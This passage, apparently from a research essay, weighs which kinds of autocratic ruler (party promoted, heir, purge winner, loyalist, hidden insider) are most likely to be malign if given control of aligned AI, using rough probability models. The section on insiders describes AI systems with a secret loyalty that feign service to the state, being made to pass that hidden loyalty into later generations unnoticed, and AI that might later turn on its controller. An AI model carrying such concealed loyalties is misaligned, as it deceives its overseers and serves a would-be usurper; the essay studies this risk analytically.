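A leader promoted by a party with working norms has usually spent decades showing that he can run large organizations, although patrons probably mattered more than results in his last few promotions. Single-party regimes have a milder record, but his colleagues may be responsible for it, so that record is weak evidence of what he would do with sole control of an AI. Gorbachev's career shows that a party can promote a restrained person, at least by accident. Such a party could keep the AI under collective control,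 which might be the public's best protection, although a committee mainly protects its own members.

A leader who has since taken control of appointments and the security forces has passed another filter, which probably favours the ruthless. Xi Jinping, who had no equal and no obvious heir in late 2026, is the most important current example. If this filter has an r of 3 and follows four promotions with an r of 1.2 each, the malign share rises from 9.8 to 24.7 percent, higher than after the struggle. But such a leader's record is also more informative. Someone who has ruled for ten years without effective checks and has not killed his opponents has given better evidence of restraint than a leader whose colleagues could have dismissed him.

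Leaders' competence is best documented for heirs. European reigns show that birth order produced kings ranging from very capable to hopeless, and nobody removed the worst before they took power. On malignity, we mostly have only the argument that birth order can't favour cruel people. A violent family might still raise a violent heir, as the Assads perhaps did. And where the father chooses among his children, the heir is partly a designated successor, as when Kim Jong Il reportedly passed over a son for being too soft.

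The formal models predict that an insecure ruler will choose a mediocre successor, and Mao's choice of Hua Guofeng roughly fits. But a ruler can only choose from the people around him, and after years of terror, nearly all of them will have helped carry it out, as all of Stalin's possible successors had. The only evidence is these models and a handful of cases, so a loyalist is especially hard to judge.

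The winner of a purge has shown that he is willing and able to destroy his rivals, so he is probably the worst person, on average, to control aligned AI. The statistical evidence is less clear than the case histories, since Kim could not show that people who seized power without a revolution were more dangerous than those who took office normally. Khrushchev was also much milder than Stalin, and probably milder than Beria would have been.

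AI might make future struggles for power worse than past ones. If the contenders knew that the winner could rule forever, they would have much more to lose, and the winner could no longer expect that showing mercy would earn mercy later. Some decent people would drop out because of the danger. Others might fight harder, horrified by what their rivals could do with permanent power.

### An insider behind the leader

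Someone other than the formal leader could gain control of the AI. Davidson and colleagues also worry about military officials and the heads of AI projects. An AI system could have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the state but really works for one person. If AI systems did most of the research, someone in charge of the project could order them to build the same loyalty into the next generation, with few humans around to notice. Later generations could then carry it into the government and the army.

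AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which an insider takes over and rules from behind a president who keeps his title. Assuming that AI itself does not take over, the team's guesses at the chance that an AI company's chief executive would use AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent. These guesses are not about autocracies, but a general or security chief could use similar methods there. Outsiders might not notice for years. They already disagree about whether Mojtaba Khamenei rules Iran or lends his authority to men from the security services.

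A ruler who appoints someone to run his AI programme faces the loyalty-competence trade-off again. An able person could steal the system, while a mediocre one might not notice that his engineers had stolen it. In the vizier example, a vizier who was right only 55 percent of the time was safe to hire, but with an AI adviser he might be right 90 percent of the time. Hiring mediocre people would then offer little protection, though the ruler could also use AI to watch them.

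An insider who takes this path passes another filter, because he has to be willing to betray his superiors and trust a system whose loyalty he can't confirm. AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to him would look the same from the outside as one planning to turn on him later. That should deter careful people, so the filter probably favours the reckless as well as the ruthless. Some of them would be wrong about their AI, and in those cases no human would be in control.

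This possibility changes the comparison between rulers, because an insider can more easily take the AI from a weak ruler. Suppose an heir has a 5 percent chance of being malign and a 50 percent chance of losing the AI to an insider, who has a 20.8 percent chance of being malign. The chance that a malign person ends up in control is then ½ × 5 + ½ × 20.8 = 12.9 percent. For a party leader with a 9.8 percent chance of being malign and a 10 percent chance of losing the AI, it is 0.9 × 9.8 + 0.1 × 20.8 = 10.9 percent. With these numbers, a malign person is more likely to end up in control under the heir, even though the heir himself is less likely to be malign than the party leader.

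### Ideology, harmless loyalists and able villains

A ruler's beliefs may matter more than his temperament. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and China's Taiping Rebellion, largely to fanaticism. It describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means against "them". Someone could fit this description without enjoying cruelty or wanting power for himself. Kim's finding that mass killings were more likely under revolutionaries with exclusionary ideologies supports this view.

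Temperament and ideology are hard to separate, though. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking dark traits to political extremism and support for violence, so a selection process that favours callous people may also favour fanatics. *What is malevolence* notes that such traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a leader who sincerely holds such convictions can still be dangerous. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that both fanatics and malevolent people are more dangerous in the long run than "pure conquerors", who have no reason to want extreme suffering and may be open to compromise.

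If ideology matters most, the founder of a revolutionary state is a greater danger than a cynical official who wins a purge in an old bureaucracy. Party promotion could produce either kind of leader, because many career officials only pretend to believe the official doctrine, but a party that seriously tests for belief might promote true fanatics. Selectors who wanted to avoid fanatics could at least look at what a candidate had said and written.

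Loyalty filters may also produce rulers who are merely harmless. Hua Guofeng and Konstantin Chernenko did much less damage than Stalin, and a ruler who wants a quiet life might leave most people alone. But servility only describes how someone treats his superiors. Once he has none, a man who spent thirty years pleasing them might be kind, or he might want revenge for decades of humiliation. He might also stay loyal to his dead patron and tell the AI to carry out the patron's wishes, in which case the patron's character could matter more than his own.

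Finally, the ability that party promotion seems to reward is an advantage only if the leader is unlikely to be malign. Suppose a malign leader does H times as much harm as a benign one does good, and an able leader has twice the effect of an ordinary one in either case. If p is the chance that the leader is malign, ability helps on average only when (1 − p) is greater than pH, which means p must be less than 1/(1 + H). If H is 9, the limit is 10 percent. Ability would then help only slightly on average in a leader with a 9.8 percent chance of being malign, and would do harm on average in one with a 20.8 percent chance.

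A very capable AI might make the ruler's own ability less important. It could plan budgets and battles for a dull loyalist as well as for a brilliant general, so a mediocre malign ruler would be almost as dangerous as a gifted one. He could still make terrible mistakes by ignoring its advice. Davidson worries that human rulers would mishandle threats and other unfamiliar dangers, but thinks one who followed an AI's advice could avoid such errors. A ruler's most useful skill might then be a willingness to listen, which leaders who rose through committees have had to practise and those who punish people for bringing bad news have mostly lost.
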